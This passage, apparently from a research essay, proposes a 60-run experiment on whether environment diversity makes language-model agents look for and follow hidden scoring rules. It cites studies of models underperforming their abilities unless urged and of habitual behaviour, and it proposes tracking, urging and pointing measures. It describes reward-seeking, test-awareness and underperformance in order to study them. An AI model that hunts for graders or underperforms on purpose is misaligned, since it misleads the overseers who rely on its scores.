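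Another test is to urge the agent to try hard and see whether the gap between its actual and possible performance closes. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better on the tower task but still scored far below what its abilities allowed. It did worse when told that its answer didn't matter. In the greenhouse, an agent with a general drive should gain little from urging, because it already tries to find out what counts. An agent that looks for the scoring rule only after urging has the skill but needs prompting to use it. If neither urging nor a direct pointer to the records helps, the agent probably lacks the skill.

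Researchers can also design tasks in which following a habit and succeeding in general require different actions. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and succeeded in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one contained a useless key, it took the key in 67.3% of runs.

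The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs without the door, so its success rate alone would not have revealed its attraction to the key. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference to its performance, so it was probably not just reacting to a particular layout. The researchers tested one model and didn't vary its training, so the experiment shows only how to detect such an attraction, not whether diverse training weakens it. For an agent that repairs code, an equivalent test would be to put a harmless error message in the greenhouse's log when stopping to fix the program would reduce the agent's reward.

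### A proposed experiment

The following proposed design combines these controls, but nobody has run it. Researchers would train agents on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 environments, with three random sets at each dose, two random seeds for each set and two model sizes, for example 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. This makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 runs. The sets would form three nested chains, with each larger set containing the smaller ones in its chain. All agents of one size would start from the same base model and have the same total training, and researchers would save copies along the way.

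The training environments would differ in their source of reward as well as their rules. In a fifth of the tasks in each environment, the prompt would leave out the scoring rule, and the way to find it would vary between environments. In a tenth of the tasks, the habit that normally earns reward in that environment would lose reward. These shares would stay the same at every dose, because maze experiments suggest that they can determine which goal an agent learns.

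The test would use 12 new tasks from four families unrelated to the training tasks. Each task would have two versions that look alike but reward different things, such as growing heavy tomatoes in one and saving water in the other. Each version would have three prompts. The plain prompt would be an instruction to do the job well, the urging prompt would add an instruction to try as hard as possible, and the pointing prompt would give the location of the scoring rule.

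The main measure, tracking (*T*), is the share of runs in which an agent pursues a standard when it earns reward, minus the share in which it pursues that standard when it doesn't. Suppose an agent saves water in 70% of runs where saving water counts and in 20% where weight counts. Then *T* is 0.5. An agent that relies on general knowledge of gardening behaves the same way in both versions, so its *T* is about 0, however well it grows tomatoes. The second measure is

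*U* = *T*<sub>plain</sub> / *T*<sub>pointing</sub>,

which is the share of its ability to follow a scoring rule that the agent uses without a pointer. If *T* rises to 0.8 with the pointing prompt, *U* is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63.

With 20 attempts at each combination, each agent would make 12 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 1,440 test runs. If the attempts were independent, chance would typically shift *T* for one agent and prompt by about 0.05, and *U* by more. The researchers would also record visits to the decoy folder, responses to misleading error messages and mentions of tests. At the lowest and highest doses, they could add the contrastive test of beliefs about the grader.

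The table sets out, before any run, what each result would mean. The cut-offs are judgements that a pilot study should check.

| Measure | Favours a unified drive | Favours habits and growing skill | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U* from 1 to 256 environments | Rises by at least 0.3 in all three chains, at both sizes | Changes by less than 0.1, while *T* with the pointing prompt rises | Changes by an amount in between, or the chains or sizes disagree |
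| Where *U* rises | In at least three of the four test families | Only in families with a familiar interface | Too few families in which agents can use the rule |
| Gain in *T* from urging at 256 environments | Less than 0.1 | At least 0.3 | In between |
| *U* for agents of equal skill | Still higher at higher doses | About equal at all doses | Too few agents of equal skill |
| Misleading error messages | Agents respond to them less as the dose rises | Agents respond about as often at 256 as at 1 | Agents rarely respond at any dose |

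Researchers should conclude that diversity produces a drive only if the first, second and fourth rows all favour one. The experiment would be inconclusive if *T* with the pointing prompt stayed below about 0.2, since *U* would then be mostly noise, or if the starting models already had a *U* above 0.8, leaving it little room to rise. A flat dose-response curve would be uninformative if *U* was still rising when training ended. An effect that appeared only in obvious tests would probably reflect the models' awareness of being tested.

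The sixty runs use only three chains, so they provide less evidence than sixty independent runs would. If each chain were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all three would rise one time in eight, which is why the table's criterion is a large rise and not just any rise. Both model sizes use the same chains, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. Two seeds are also too few to show reliably whether only some runs acquire a drive. A second stage with more doses and repeats could examine any apparent threshold.

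Even a clear result in favour of a drive would show only that diversity made agents look for standards of success and follow them in unfamiliar tasks. The agents might not want reward for its own sake, or care about anything after the task ends.

### Cost and smaller versions

If each run used as much computing as Zeng and colleagues' runs, 60 runs would take 21,000 to 90,000 chip-hours. The total could be higher, because the proposed tasks take many steps and one of the models is larger. For comparison, AdA and its teacher trained for about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, or about 54,000 chip-hours for one agent.

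The smallest useful step is to check the measures on two models with planted traits, one trained to look for the scoring rule in every kind of task and the other trained to follow a separate routine for each kind. If *U* didn't clearly distinguish them on new tasks, there would be little point in running the other 60.

A toy version could then use a much smaller model and simple text games with hidden scoring rules. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on games such as Sokoban took about 12 hours on one chip. At that rate, 60 runs would take about a month on one chip or under four days on eight. The toy version could show whether *U* can rise with diversity at all and how much the chains differ. It couldn't show what happens in larger models, since the AdA results suggest that model size changes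 the effect of diversity.

Researchers could also train only at the lowest and highest doses, using three chains, two seeds and one model size. These 12 runs would take 4,200 to 18,000 chip-hours at Zeng and colleagues' rate. They could show whether *U* rises between the two doses, but not whether the rise is sudden.

*CUA-Gym* describes reinforcement learning as prohibitively expensive for comparing so many sets of environments, so it trains its copies to imitate a stronger model. Imitation would also make the proposal much cheaper, but it wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning teaches models to look for scoring rules. If the stronger model looked for them, its imitators would probably learn to do so too, even if reinforcement learning on the same environments would not have taught them to.
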